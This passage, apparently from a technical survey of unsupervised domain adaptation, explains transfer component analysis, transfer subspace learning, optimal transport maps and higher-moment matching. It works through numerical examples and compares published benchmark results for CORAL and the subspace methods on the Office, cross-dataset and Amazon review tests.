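Subspace alignment never measures how far apart the projected data are. *Transfer component analysis* (TCA), which Pan and colleagues first presented in 2009, chooses its directions by such a measure, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If φ(x) is the list of features that a kernel k attaches to an example x, then

MMD = ‖ (1/n_S) Σ φ(source examples) − (1/n_T) Σ φ(target examples) ‖

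The list may be infinitely long, but nobody has to write it out, because k(x, y) is the dot product of φ(x) and φ(y). Squaring the distance and multiplying out gives

MMD² = (average k within the source) + (average k within the target) − 2 × (average k between the domains)

For example, take two source readings at −1 and 1 and two target readings at −2 and 2. Both domains have a mean of zero, so the linear kernel k(x, y) = xy gives an MMD of zero. The Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − y)²/2) averages 0.568 within the source, 0.500 within the target and 0.309 between them. MMD² is then 0.568 + 0.500 − 2 × 0.309 = 0.450, which is above zero because the target is more spread out.

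The *kernel matrix* K contains the value of k for every pair of examples pooled from the two domains, so it has n = n_S + n_T rows and columns. A second matrix, L, contains the weights for the averages: 1/n_S² for a pair of source examples, 1/n_T² for a pair of target examples, and −1/(n_S n_T) for a mixed pair. Multiplying each entry of K by the matching entry of L and summing the products gives MMD², which equals the trace tr(KL).

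An earlier method by some of the same researchers, maximum mean discrepancy embedding (MMDE), treats the entries of K as unknowns and looks for a K with a small MMD and a large variance. Its running time grows as n^6.5, so twice as much data takes about 90 times as long. It also produces coordinates only for the examples it started with, not for readings that arrive later.

### How transfer component analysis chooses its directions

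TCA starts from an ordinary kernel and learns only how to combine its values. The new feature of an example is a weighted sum of its similarities to all n examples. With m new features, the weights form a matrix W with n rows and m columns, and the new coordinates of all the examples are the rows of KW. Pan and colleagues choose W by solving

min over W of tr(WᵀKLKW) + μ tr(WᵀW), subject to WᵀKHKW = I

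The term tr(WᵀKLKW) is the squared distance between the source mean and the target mean in the new coordinates. The term with μ penalises large weights and ensures that the solution exists. The matrix H subtracts the overall mean, so the constraint fixes the total variance of each new feature across both domains and makes the new features uncorrelated. Without the constraint, the best solution would be W = 0, which puts every example at the same point.

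Setting the derivative to zero gives an eigenvector problem. The columns of W are the m leading eigenvectors of

(KLK + μI)^(−1) KHK

The leading eigenvectors are those for which the variance is large relative to the sum of the mean gap and the penalty. Finding m of them takes time proportional to m n², so doubling the number of examples quadruples the time. For a new example x, one calculates its similarity to each of the n original examples, collects the similarities in a vector k_x, and computes the coordinates Wᵀk_x, without recalculating anything else.

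With a linear kernel, each new feature is a direction in the original data. In the example with four office and kitchen readings, when access point A drops to half power, the domain means differ by 3 dB in A and not at all in B. With one component and a small μ, TCA keeps B and discards A. Measured from the mean, B is 3 and −1 for the office readings and 1 and −3 for the kitchen readings, so the best cut-off classifies three of the four correctly. This 75% accuracy is better than the source-only baseline's 50%, but subtracting each domain's mean from A gave 100%. With two components, TCA would also keep A, and an unpenalised linear classifier would make the same predictions as before.

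Now suppose that A works normally and everyone has gone to the kitchen. The target means are lower by 2 in A and by 1 in B. The only direction without a gap is a − 2b, where the office readings score −3 and 3, as do the kitchen readings. TCA therefore removes the only information that separated the rooms, although the source-only classifier was right about every phone.

The objective uses only the means of the new features. If we have already subtracted each domain's mean, the domain means are equal in every direction under a linear kernel, and TCA reduces to a principal component analysis of the combined datasets. With a kernel such as the Gaussian, the underlying features are similarities to particular examples, so their averages also depend on the spread and shape of the data. But TCA aligns the means of only the m combinations it keeps, so the projected distributions can still differ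 when the objective is small.

Pan and colleagues still have to assume that similar inputs lead to correct labels. They search for a φ that keeps the MMD small and the variance large, and then write, "We then assume that such a φ satisfies" the condition that P(y|φ(x)) is approximately the same across domains. They call this weaker than the usual assumption because it allows P(y|x) to change for the raw inputs. Even if a good φ exists, the eigenvectors may not give it. In the kitchen example, the projection a − 2b makes the input distributions identical, but a phone with a given score has a 50% chance of being in the office in the source and no chance in the target.

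### Five toy datasets

Pan and colleagues illustrate these trade-offs with five invented datasets, each with two features and two classes. They project each dataset to one dimension, using a linear kernel and μ = 1, and then classify the target examples with a nearest-neighbour rule.

| Dataset | Original data | Other projection | TCA | TCA with source labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One feature separates the classes, the other is weak noise | 82% | 60% (matching only) | 86% | – |
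| 2. The direction with most variance keeps the domains apart | 50% | 48% (variance only) | 82% | – |
| 3. Source labels point in a useful direction | 69% | – | 56% | 79% |
| 4. Classes differ along different directions in each domain | 60% | – | 90% | 68% |
| 5. Each domain forms two moon shapes | 70% | – | – | 83%, or 91% with smoothing |

In the first dataset, the "matching only" method is *stationary subspace analysis*, which finds directions along which the means and variances agree across domains. They agree best for the noise feature, so the method keeps that feature and loses the information that separates the classes, and accuracy falls by 22 points. TCA's variance constraint prevents this, but TCA improves accuracy over the original data by only 4 points. In the second dataset, principal component analysis keeps the direction with the most variance, which is the one that separates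 the domains, and does no better than guessing, while TCA reaches 82% accuracy.

The third dataset shows negative transfer. The direction that TCA selects mixes the classes, and accuracy drops from 69% without adaptation to 56%. Pan and colleagues write that TCA and its semi-supervised version can both do better than methods without adaptation, but plain TCA does worse here.

Their remedy is *semi-supervised TCA*, whose constraint accounts for how strongly the new features depend on the source labels as well as for their variance. A parameter γ balances the two, and they recommend setting it to 0.5. On the third dataset, this method raises accuracy to 79%.

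In the fourth dataset, using the source labels lowers accuracy from 90% to 68%, which is still above the 60% without any projection. The labels steer the projection towards the direction that separates the source classes, but a different direction separates the target classes. Whether source labels help therefore depends on whether the two domains share a separating direction. This can't be determined from unlabelled target data, so someone without target labels would have no direct way to tell which version of TCA to use on the third and fourth datasets.

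The fifth dataset tests another addition, a penalty that keeps neighbouring examples close together in the new space. The penalty helps when each class forms a continuous curve, and it raises accuracy on this dataset from 83% to 91%. The researchers designed all five datasets to make a point, so the results show what can happen but not how often.

### The WiFi experiment

In the same paper, Pan and colleagues applied TCA to the WiFi contest dataset, with all 621 labelled readings as the source. They set aside 2,328 of the 3,128 later readings for testing and used up to 800 others as unlabelled target data. They trained a linear regression model with a penalty on large weights to predict two-dimensional positions, and measured the average distance between predicted and true positions over ten repetitions. The kernel was exp(−‖x − y‖/σ), and they tuned σ and μ on 50 labelled source readings.

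The paper reports the error distances only in plots. With 15 components and 400 unlabelled readings, TCA and its semi-supervised version have errors between 2.2 and 2.9 metres at every plotted value of μ. In a comparison with three models that do not adapt, including plain regression, all the errors fall between 2 and 8 metres. Both versions of TCA did better than kernel principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance in the kernel's feature space without regard to domain.

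Kernel principal component analysis still improved accuracy considerably. Pan and colleagues explain that WiFi readings are very noisy and that projecting them into fewer dimensions removes some of the noise. So some of TCA's advantage over the source-only baseline probably comes from removing noise, which would help even without shift. The additional gain from reducing the distance between domains is TCA's improvement over kernel principal component analysis.

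Reducing the distance alone also worked badly here. Pan and colleagues tried this with stationary subspace analysis and a version of TCA that replaces the variance constraint with WᵀW = I, and the errors were large enough that the plot including them needs a scale running up to 100 metres. Methods that give more weight to source readings resembling target readings also did much worse than TCA. Pan and colleagues again attribute this to noise, since these methods compare the original readings directly.

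The semi-supervised version did better than plain TCA, which the paper attributes to similar readings usually coming from nearby positions. MMDE, TCA's predecessor, did better than both. This comparison used the same target readings for adaptation and testing, because MMDE cannot place new readings in its subspace. With 15 components, all three methods had errors between 1.6 and 3 metres. The plot of training times runs from 1 to 100,000 seconds, and MMDE was by far the slowest.

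Pan and colleagues describe TCA as insensitive to its settings. That seems right for μ, but their plot for the kernel width σ spans 0 to 55 metres, which suggests that some widths gave useless results. Tuning σ on source readings apparently avoided those widths in this dataset. A larger shift between the two periods could make source readings less useful for choosing σ.

### Transfer subspace learning

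TCA has one built-in goal for the projection, which is to keep variance. Si, Tao and Geng (2010), in *Bregman divergence-based regularization for transfer subspace learning*, leave that goal open. They take an existing projection method and add a penalty for the difference between the source and target distributions after projection. Gnassounou and colleagues write the problem as

min over W of F(W) + μ D(W), subject to WᵀW = I

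The columns of W are the directions to keep. F is the objective of the existing method, and D is the difference between the domains. For principal component analysis, F is minus the variance of the projected data. For Fisher's linear discriminant analysis, F is small when examples of the same class are close together and the classes are far apart, so it uses source labels. Locality preserving projections keep neighbouring examples close. Si, Tao and Geng also added the penalty to two other methods that use local neighbourhoods to separate classes.

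D is a *Bregman divergence*. Such a divergence starts from a convex function f and measures the gap between f(u) and the value at u of the straight line that touches f at v. With f(u) = u² the gap is

u² − [v² + 2v(u − v)] = (u − v)²

Applied to the probability densities of the two projected domains, p_S and p_T, and added up over all points, this gives the quadratic distance

D = ∫ (p_S(y) − p_T(y))² dy

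Nobody knows the densities, so the method has to estimate them from the data. In 2009 Si, Tao and Chan, in *Cross-domain Web Image Annotation*, described how, for a related method. They place a small Gaussian bump on each projected example and average the bumps, a technique called *kernel density estimation*. The integral of a product of two Gaussian bumps is itself a Gaussian function of the distance between their centres. So the integral turns into sums over pairs of examples:

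D = (average G within the source) + (average G within the target) − 2 × (average G between the domains)

G is a Gaussian whose covariance is the sum of the two bumps' covariances. The formula has the same form as squared MMD, and if all the bumps have the same covariance, D is the squared MMD of the projected data with a Gaussian kernel, times a constant. For the readings at −1 and 1 and those at −2 and 2, with bumps of variance ½, the squared MMD is 0.450 and the constant is 0.399, so D is 0.18.

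TCA applies the kernel to the original data, then projects the result and compares only the means. Transfer subspace learning projects first and then applies the kernel, so its penalty also responds to differences in spread and shape within the subspace. Solving an eigenvector problem no longer gives the solution, so Si, Tao and Chan use gradient descent, which changes W in small steps and can stop at a solution that is only locally best. Each step compares every pair of examples, about a million ordered pairs for 621 source and 400 target readings. Density estimates need far more data as the number of dimensions grows, which is another reason to project into only a few.

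The width of the bumps determines which differences between the domains the method can detect. In skada, Gnassounou and colleagues give the bumps the same covariance as the projected domain. The estimated density then has twice the variance of the data, which can blur fine detail and merge two separate clusters into one.

Si, Tao and Geng tested the penalty with principal component analysis on modelling faces across datasets, and with the four other methods on recognising faces and sorting texts. They conclude that it is effective for both kinds of data. The 2009 experiments used web images and a harder kind of shift. In one, the researchers learned the subspace from six kinds of animal and tested it on six others, with one labelled image of each new kind for reference. Their method did better than five other subspace methods, including MMDE, at 5, 10, 20 and 50 dimensions. In unsupervised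 adaptation, the classes are the same in both domains and the target has no labels, so these results are only indirect evidence for the 2010 method.

Baktashmotlagh (2014) also uses kernel density estimates but compares them by the Hellinger distance, which is based on the differences between the square roots of the densities. The quadratic distance depends mostly on regions where the densities are high, and taking square roots gives sparser regions more influence. On object images, the versions using the Hellinger distance did better than the corresponding ones using MMD.

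Existing code for these methods should be checked before it is used in tests. The skada library offers three choices of F for transfer subspace learning, with Fisher's as the default. As written, the Fisher option minimises the ratio of the spread of the class means to the total spread, whereas Fisher's criterion maximises it. For the four office and kitchen readings, Fisher's direction is 2a − b, which separates the rooms perfectly, but the code's ratio is lowest for a − 2b, on which the two rooms are indistinguishable.

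The library's version of TCA also differs from the paper. It applies μ to the MMD term instead of the weight penalty, so a large μ in the code corresponds to a small one in the paper. It then passes (I + μKLK)^(−1)KHK to an eigenvector routine for symmetric matrices. This matrix is generally not symmetric, and the routine reads only half of it, so the components can differ from those that Pan and colleagues derived. Poor scores from either implementation would be weak evidence against the original methods.

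## What did the original experiments show?

Between 2013 and 2016, researchers tested these methods mainly on photographs of objects, and the results depended heavily on how they turned each photograph into numbers. When *Unsupervised Visual Domain Adaptation Using Subspace Alignment* (Fernando, Habrard and colleagues, 2013) introduced subspace alignment, researchers usually used hand-made features, which count how often each of several hundred small visual patterns occurs in an image. The same year, *DeCAF* introduced features from a neural network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In tests that allowed a few target labels, the network features did far better than the hand-made ones. They also placed images of the same kind of object close together even when the images came from different cameras. The source-only baseline was therefore much harder to beat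 by the time CORAL appeared in 2015.

### The benchmarks

Office contains 4,110 images of 31 kinds of object in three domains: product images from Amazon, webcam pictures, and pictures from a digital SLR camera (DSLR). Training on one domain and testing on another gives six shifts. Office-Caltech10 keeps the ten kinds of object that Office shares with another collection, Caltech-256, and adds that collection as a fourth domain, which gives twelve shifts.

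For Office-Caltech10, researchers usually drew 20 labelled source images per category (8 for DSLR, which has fewer images), adapted using all the target images without their labels, and tested on those same target images. They repeated this 20 times and averaged the results. Because the test images were also used for adaptation, the scores don't measure how well a method handles new target images.

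*A Testbed for Cross-Dataset Analysis* (2014) aligned the categories of twelve existing image collections. Sun and colleagues used three of them: Caltech-256, ImageNet and SUN (a collection of scenes). The three share 40 categories and have 2,626 to 4,000 images each. In this test, all the source images had labels, and the features came from the pretrained network.

The last benchmark tests whether a classifier can tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, using counts of 400 words as features. Its four domains are kitchen appliances, DVDs, books and electronics, each with 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, compared with 10% on Office-Caltech10 and about 3% on the other two image tests.

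### CORAL and the subspace methods compared

Sun and colleagues tuned their linear support vector machine's one hyperparameter by cross-validation on the source data. The table gives their average accuracies on the target data. "Network" means the 4,096 outputs of the pretrained network's seventh layer, fc7.

| Benchmark | Features | Source-only | TCA | Subspace alignment | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
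| Office-Caltech10 | Hand-made | 37.8% | 45.7% | 45.9% | 46.7% |
| Office | Network | 64.4% | 53.1% | 54.0% | 66.9% |
| Cross-dataset, 40 categories | Network | 38.5% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 40.2% |
| Amazon reviews | Word counts | 76.7% | 63.0% | 77.0% | 78.0% |

All three corrections added 8 or 9 points with hand-made features, but the two subspace methods lost 10 to 13 points with network features, which is severe negative transfer. CORAL beat the source-only baseline on all 28 shifts behind these averages, but its average gain was only 1.3 to 2.5 points on the other benchmarks, compared with 8.9 points with hand-made features. A later survey, *Domain Adaptation for Visual Applications* (2017), also reports that gains with network features are often small, and much smaller than with hand-made ones.

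TCA did not always help, even with simple features. It lost almost 14 points on the reviews, where kernel mean matching, which gives more weight to source examples that resemble the target, scored 77.8%, almost the same as CORAL. Fernando and colleagues ran another test with hand-made features, on five categories shared by ImageNet, Caltech-256 and LabelMe. The source-only baseline averaged 45.4%, TCA 44.9% and subspace alignment 50.1%.

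CORAL's advantage also shrank when the baseline was trained on more source images. Sun and colleagues repeated the Office-Caltech10 test using all the source images. CORAL still led on average, with 48.8% against 41.1% for the source-only baseline, but it did worse on three of the twelve shifts, including Amazon to DSLR, where it scored 39.5% against the baseline's 44.6%. In Sun and colleagues' 2016 chapter, the baseline on Office was a pretrained network that was trained further, or fine-tuned, on all the source images. It scored 70.1%, compared with 70.4% for CORAL and 72.1% for Deep CORAL.

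A gain of 0.3 points is smaller than the difference between laboratories. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Residual Transfer Networks* (2016) reports 68.8% for a very similar fine-tuned network on the same six shifts. It also reports 86.1% for the fine-tuned network on Office-Caltech10, where Sun and colleagues' baseline with hand-made features scored 37.8%. Some of that increase comes from using all the source images, but it is several times larger than the gain from any correction on the hand-made features.

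### Why did the subspace methods lose accuracy on network features?

Sun and colleagues noticed that CORAL's lead over other methods was much larger on network features than on hand-made ones, and suggested that this might be because network features are more strongly correlated. High-level features respond to parts of objects, and parts such as an arm and a head tend to appear together. As evidence, the researchers cite the largest variances, which were 354 for sixth-layer network features and 27 for hand-made ones.

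This explanation does not convincingly account for CORAL's lead. With sixth-layer features on Office, CORAL averaged 64.0% and subspace alignment 49.1%, but the source-only baseline scored 62.2%. So 13.1 of the 14.9 points between the two methods come from subspace alignment falling below the baseline, and only 1.8 from CORAL improving on it. The comparison of variances is also less striking than it looks, because the network layer has 4,096 features and the hand-made set has 800. If the features are standardised, the first component holds about 9% of the total variance in the network layer and 3% in the hand-made set. Strong correlations should suit the subspace methods, since a few components then retain more of the data. And the variance within one domain does not measure the difference between two domains, which is what CORAL corrects.

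A more likely cause is that the subspace methods discard dimensions. Webcam and DSLR pictures in Office are so alike that a source-only classifier trained on fc7 features of the webcam images correctly classified 97.4% of the DSLR images. Accuracy fell to 84.0% with TCA and 80.6% with subspace alignment, while CORAL, which keeps every feature, reached 98.2%. The subspace methods also lowered accuracy from ImageNet to Caltech-256, the easiest of the cross-dataset shifts, where the source-only classifier scored 73.8%, TCA 54.0% and subspace alignment 52.0%.

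On hand-made features, the same loss of dimensions helps, presumably because much of what it removes is noise. Fernando and colleagues tested projection with and without alignment on Office-Caltech10, using a nearest-neighbour classifier. Averaged over the twelve shifts, accuracy was 26.2% with the original features, 41.8% after projecting both domains onto the target's strongest components, and 44.2% with subspace alignment, so projection alone accounts for 15.6 of the 18 points gained. Sun and Saenko report that the best number of components for hand-made features on these datasets was always between 10 and 100. That may be too few for network features, which contain far more usable information, particularly when there are 31 or 40 categories to separate.

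It also matters who ran the experiments. For subspace alignment on hand-made features, the CORAL paper reports the figures that Fernando and colleagues had published, but Sun and colleagues ran the code themselves on the network features. Fernando and colleagues also tested network features, on three of the six Office shifts, using the sixth layer and a support vector machine. Their averages can be compared with Sun and colleagues' results for the same shifts and layer.

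| Method | Tests by the subspace alignment team | Tests by the CORAL team |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 76.9% | 80.1% |
| TCA | 73.8% | 67.7% |
| Subspace alignment | 77.1% | 63.7% |

Subspace alignment matched the baseline in its inventors' tests but scored 16 points below it in a competing team's. Both teams had an interest in the outcome. The number of components could explain much of the difference, and so could the scaling of the features, since Fernando and colleagues found that most of the methods they compared failed to improve on the baseline unless they first standardised the data. The rerun on Office-Caltech10 with all the source images also suggests that differences in setup affected the results. Subspace alignment's average oddly fell from 45.9% to 41.5% with more labelled data, but the first figure came from Fernando and colleagues and the second from Sun and colleagues.

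The baselines also varied. Sun and colleagues highlight that CORAL raised accuracy from 56% to 86% on the shift from DSLR to webcam with hand-made features. Fernando and colleagues' source-only classifier scored 70.9% on the same shift, and with that baseline CORAL's gain would be about half as large.

All three teams found some negative transfer from TCA with network features on Office. The loss was smallest in the 2016 paper on residual transfer networks, where TCA reached 65.8% and the fine-tuned network 68.8%. Its researchers set TCA's kernel width from the typical distance between examples, and chose other settings using one labelled target image per category on one shift. On Office-Caltech10, TCA was slightly ahead of the fine-tuned network, at 87.0% to 86.1%. The loss of more than 11 points in the CORAL paper is therefore near the worst of TCA's results on such features, though the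 loss could be larger with a different classifier. In Fernando and colleagues' tests on the three Office shifts, TCA with nearest neighbours averaged 44%, compared with 73% without adaptation.

A fourth group's results suggest that even well-chosen subspaces helped little. In *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015), Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues used noisy images from Bing searches as the source, and Caltech-256 and SUN as targets. One of them, Tinne Tuytelaars, had helped develop subspace alignment. They split the Bing images into two subsets, aligned each with the target, and kept whichever gave higher target accuracy, a choice that requires target labels. Even with this advantage, the method did no better than training on all the Bing images without adaptation. A simpler procedure, repeatedly labeling the target images with the source classifier and adding the most confident ones to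 the training set, worked consistently.

### Can a classifier still tell the domains apart?

Fernando and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell source images from target images. After subspace alignment, it did little better than guessing (50%). The table shows its accuracy on held-out images from Office-Caltech10 alongside the average object classification accuracy from the same paper.

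| Features | Telling domains apart | Objects, nearest neighbour | Objects, support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.1% | 26.2% | 38.6% |
| Both projected onto source components | 99.0% | 40.1% | 42.2% |
| Both projected onto target components | 99.0% | 41.8% | 42.3% |
| Geodesic flow kernel | 74.3% | 39.8% | 43.4% |
| Subspace alignment | 53.2% | 44.2% | 45.9% |

Subspace alignment removed almost every difference between the domains that a linear classifier could detect, and it had the best accuracy on objects. But on average, more than half of its predictions were still wrong. Its average accuracy was also raised by the two shifts between webcam and DSLR, which are much easier than the rest. With the support vector machine, accuracy was 78% and 82% on these two shifts and between 31% and 47% on the other ten.

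Errors could remain because the alignment put some target objects near the wrong source objects, which the domain test cannot detect, or because the features are too weak to identify the objects in any domain. There is evidence that weak features are at least part of the problem. Tommasi and colleagues trained and tested a classifier within Caltech-256, so there was no shift, and across 40 categories it classified only 25% of images correctly with hand-made features and 73% with network features. Low accuracy after alignment therefore does not prove that the alignment failed. To measure how much of the error comes from the shift, one would need to compare the aligned classifier with one trained on labelled target images using the same features.

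A score near 50% does not mean the distributions are identical either, because a linear classifier is poor at detecting differences in spread. In the two-building example, subspace alignment changes nothing, so the spreads along the second component remain 1 and 1.8. If the readings follow bell curves, the best linear rule for telling the buildings apart is right only 57% of the time.

The table also shows that domain separability is a poor guide to accuracy. Projecting both domains onto the target's components made them slightly easier to tell apart, yet raised nearest-neighbour accuracy by 15.6 points. The geodesic flow kernel made the domains much harder to tell apart than the projection did, but its nearest-neighbour accuracy was 2 points lower.

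Tommasi and colleagues found the same mismatch when they compared network features with hand-made ones. The network features made it easier to identify which collection an image came from, but they also transferred better between collections. These features raised the accuracy of an ImageNet-trained classifier on Caltech-256 from 14.5% to 64.1%, although the network's own training on ImageNet probably helped.

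## What can still differ when means and covariances agree?

A linear correction can be exact. Suppose the target distribution is what we would get by changing each source example's features from x to xB + c, for a fixed matrix B and vector c, and keeping its label. For example, when an access point drops to half power, B is the identity and c is (−3, 0). If we knew B and c, we could apply them to the labelled source data and get the same joint distribution of inputs and labels as the target. Training on the transformed data would then be as good as training on labelled target data.

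*Concentration bounds for linear Monge mapping estimation and optimal transport domain adaptation* (Flamary, Lounici and Ferrari, 2019) builds its method on this assumption and gives sensor drift and changes in data acquisition as examples. The assumption is strict because the same map must apply to every class and the class proportions must stay the same. Even when it holds, B still has to be found. The two covariance matrices determine only part of B, and the two means give c only once B is known.

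### The free rotation

CORAL whitens the source data and then recolours them. Any rotation Q (or mirror image), for which QᵀQ = I, can go between the two steps:

A = C_S^(−1/2) Q C_T^(1/2)

The whitening cancels C_S as before, so the new covariance matrix is

AᵀC_S A = C_T^(1/2) QᵀQ C_T^(1/2) = C_T

So every Q gives a perfect match. The true B has this form for some Q, but we cannot identify that Q from second-order statistics. With two features, B has four entries and a covariance matrix has three distinct ones, so one number, the rotation angle, remains free. With 4,096 features, about 8.4 million numbers remain free.

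CORAL uses Q = I. Sun and colleagues derive an equation that every Q satisfies, then pick the simplest solution. This choice is reasonable because Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015) prove in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* that, of five common ways of whitening data that differ only by a rotation, the symmetric one, C^(−1/2), moves the data least. *Gradient-Free Topology Adaptation for Power Flow Surrogates via In-Context Whitening* (2026), a paper on fast approximate models of electricity grids, also uses this whitening so that each whitened number still corresponds to its own physical quantity.

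CORAL moves the data as little as possible in each of its two steps, but not over both together. The map that does is the *linear optimal transport map*, also called the linear Monge map:

A = C_S^(−1/2) (C_S^(1/2) C_T C_S^(1/2))^(1/2) C_S^(−1/2)

This matrix is symmetric, and Flamary and colleagues state that it equals the true B whenever B is symmetric and positive definite, for any distribution with finite variances, not only bell curves. "Symmetric" means that feature 1 leaks into feature 2 as strongly as feature 2 leaks into feature 1. "Positive definite" means that the map never turns an example, measured from the mean, by 90 degrees or more. If B is symmetric, then C_T = B C_S B, and the expression inside the large brackets is the square of C_S^(1/2) B C_S^(1/2). Taking the square root and cancelling the outer factors leaves B.

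For a symmetric, positive definite B, CORAL is exact only if B commutes with C_S (B C_S = C_S B). In that case, the true change only stretches or shrinks the data along the source's principal components. The two-building example was such a case, so both methods would give the same answer there.

They disagree when a shift mixes features with different variances. Suppose two sensors have variances of 4 and 1 in the source and no covariance. In the target, each sensor's reading is twice its old value plus the other sensor's old value. Then

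B = [2 1; 1 2]  and  C_T = [17 10; 10 8]

The optimal transport formula returns B exactly. CORAL's formula returns [1.89 0.82; 1.64 2.30], which also produces the covariance matrix C_T but differs from B by a rotation Q of about 9 degrees. It moves a reading of (2, 0) to (3.8, 1.6) instead of (4, 2). The transport map moves the data an average squared distance of 10.0, compared with 10.3 for CORAL. Standardising each feature first, as CORAL does in practice, would not recover B in this example. It does make CORAL exact when the shift only rescales each feature separately, because standardising already undoes that.

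### How well the transport map works

Flamary and colleagues also study how much data estimating the transport map takes. If the map can have any shape, the error of the best possible estimate can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of examples and d the number of features. With ten features, halving the error would take about 1,000 times as much data. Restricting the map to be linear makes the error shrink as n^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as much data.

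They call this rate dimension-free, and its exponent does not depend on the dimension d. But the bound also contains the *effective rank* of each covariance matrix, which is the total variance divided by the largest variance along any direction. Their theorem assumes that the variance along every direction lies between two fixed constants, so the effective rank and the bound both grow in proportion to d.

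One simulation shifted half of ten features by 10 units and mixed all ten with a random matrix. The source-only baseline had 50% accuracy on two classes. After the correction, the error approached the lowest possible value as the sample size grew. However, the matrix came from a distribution that produces only symmetric, positive definite matrices, so the simulation covers only maps that the method can recover.

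They also added motion blur to images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels. The linear map needed about 1,000 images per domain to become accurate, but ten images gave a good estimate when they also assumed that the blur was the same across the image. With either version and enough images, a network trained on sharp digits did as well on blurred digits as one trained on labelled blurred digits. So when the shift is the kind of map that the correction assumes, these corrections can recover practically all of the lost accuracy.

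### A rotation that leaves the covariances unchanged

Neither method can recover a rotation of the data themselves. For example, suppose two classes are equally common. Feature 1 is 0.9 for one class and −0.9 for the other, plus Gaussian noise with variance 0.19, and feature 2 is pure noise with variance 1. Feature 1 has variance 0.81 + 0.19 = 1. Both features have mean 0 and their covariance is 0, so the covariance matrix is the identity.

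The best classifier uses the sign of feature 1. It makes an error when the noise exceeds 0.9, which is 2.06 times its standard deviation of 0.436 and happens 1.9% of the time. Now suppose the target is the same data rotated by some angle, as could happen to two axes of a motion sensor if people carried their phones tilted. The covariance matrix is still the identity, but the source classifier now uses a mixture of the label and the noise. After a 45-degree rotation, feature 1 is ±0.64 plus noise with variance 0.595, so the signal-to-noise ratio drops from 2.06 to 0.83 and the error rises to 20%.

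| Rotation of the target | Error of the source classifier | Error after CORAL | Error if trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 15° | 3.9% | 3.9% | 1.9% |
| 30° | 11% | 11% | 1.9% |
| 45° | 20% | 20% | 1.9% |
| 90° | 50% | 50% | 1.9% |
| 180° | 98% | 98% | 1.9% |

CORAL changes nothing because C_S and C_T are both the identity, which makes A the identity too. The optimal transport map is also the identity. Transfer component analysis with a linear kernel finds no gap between the means. The variance is 1 in every direction, so the component that subspace alignment keeps depends on chance variation in the sample. Yet the shift destroyed no information, and a classifier trained on target labels would be as accurate as before.

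The practical effect depends on the size of the rotation. A 15-degree rotation causes a loss of only 2 points. Large rotations are unlikely when each feature keeps its meaning, as when the same network processes the images from both domains. They are more plausible for sensors that can turn, or for features from two separately trained networks, where feature 7 in one need not correspond to feature 7 in the other.

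### Fourth moments

The rotation is still detectable, because the rotated data have a different shape. The *k-th central moment* of a feature is the average of its distance from the mean, raised to the power k. The second is the variance. For a bell curve with variance 1, the fourth moment is 3. For a feature whose values form two separate clusters, it is lower, because fewer values are far from the mean. For feature 1 in the source, it is

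0.9⁴ + 6 × 0.9² × 0.19 + 3 × 0.19² = 0.656 + 0.923 + 0.108 = 1.69

Along a direction at an angle φ to the label axis, the fourth moment is 3 − 1.31 cos⁴φ. After a 45-degree rotation, it is 2.67 for both features instead of 1.69 for one and 3 for the other. One could therefore find the label axis in the target without labels by looking for the direction with the lowest fourth moment. Methods for separating mixed signals, such as several voices recorded by several microphones, use fourth-order statistics in a similar way. The approach fails if the data follow a single bell curve, because a bell curve with equal variance in every direction is unchanged by rotation.

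The fourth moment gives the axis but not its direction, since x⁴ is the same for x and −x. Because the two clusters have the same size and shape, rotations of 45 and 225 degrees give the same distribution of target inputs, and unlabelled data cannot show which one occurred. Rotating back by the right angle lowers the error to 1.9%, but rotating back by the wrong one raises it to 98%. If one class were larger, the third moment would differ from zero and its sign would give the direction, provided that the same class was larger in both domains. Otherwise, one has to assume that the smaller rotation is the true one.

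### Methods that match higher moments

Several methods train a neural network to match statistics beyond means and covariances. They penalise differences in these statistics between a layer's source and target outputs, as Deep CORAL does for covariances. This pushes the network towards features for which more than the covariances agree, without calculating a rotation.

Zellinger, Lughofer and colleagues (2017), in *Central Moment Discrepancy (CMD) for Domain-Invariant Representation Learning*, compare moments one order at a time. If the outputs lie between a and b, their distance is

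‖mean_S − mean_T‖ / |b − a| + Σ ‖C_k(source) − C_k(target)‖ / |b − a|^k

where C_k lists the k-th central moment of each feature and the sum runs from k = 2 to K. They use K = 5. They prove that if the distance includes all orders and also the products of different features, it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The practical version omits those products, so it misses some differences that CORAL detects. If the readings in the two buildings follow bell curves, for instance, each access point has the same distribution in both, and the distance is zero although the covariances are 4 and 1.76.

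CORAL and central moment discrepancy both miss the shift in this variation on the rotation example. In the source, the label axis runs along the diagonal on which features a and b rise together, and in the target it runs along the diagonal on which b falls as a rises. Each feature has the same distribution in both domains and both covariance matrices are the identity, so both methods measure a distance of zero, yet the source classifier is right half of the time on the target. The domains do differ in the average of a³b, which is −0.33 in the source and +0.33 in the target.

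In *HoMM*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2019) also match such products. For order p, their higher-order moment matching multiplies together every combination of p features, averages each product over the examples, and compares the averages across domains. Order 1 compares means, order 2 is equivalent to CORAL once the means are zero, and order 4 includes products such as a³b. With 128 features there are about 2 million products at order 3 and 268 million at order 4, so the method compares products only within small groups of features, or compares a random sample of products.

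A third approach is maximum mean discrepancy with a *universal* kernel such as the Gaussian, for which the distance is zero only if the distributions are equal (*Deep Transfer Learning with Joint Adaptation Networks*, 2016). *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks* (2015) applies this distance to the last three layers of a network and combines several kernels to avoid depending on a single kernel width.

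### What the experiments gained

Zellinger and colleagues tested central moment discrepancy on the Amazon reviews, with 5,000 features per review. Accuracy averaged 75.2% for the source-only baseline, 78.1% with a Gaussian-kernel discrepancy and 79.8% with their method, which needed no tuning. On Office, their method raised a network's average accuracy from 75.5% to 79.9%. Deep CORAL gained 2 points on the same benchmark but started from a weaker network, so the two gains are not strictly comparable.

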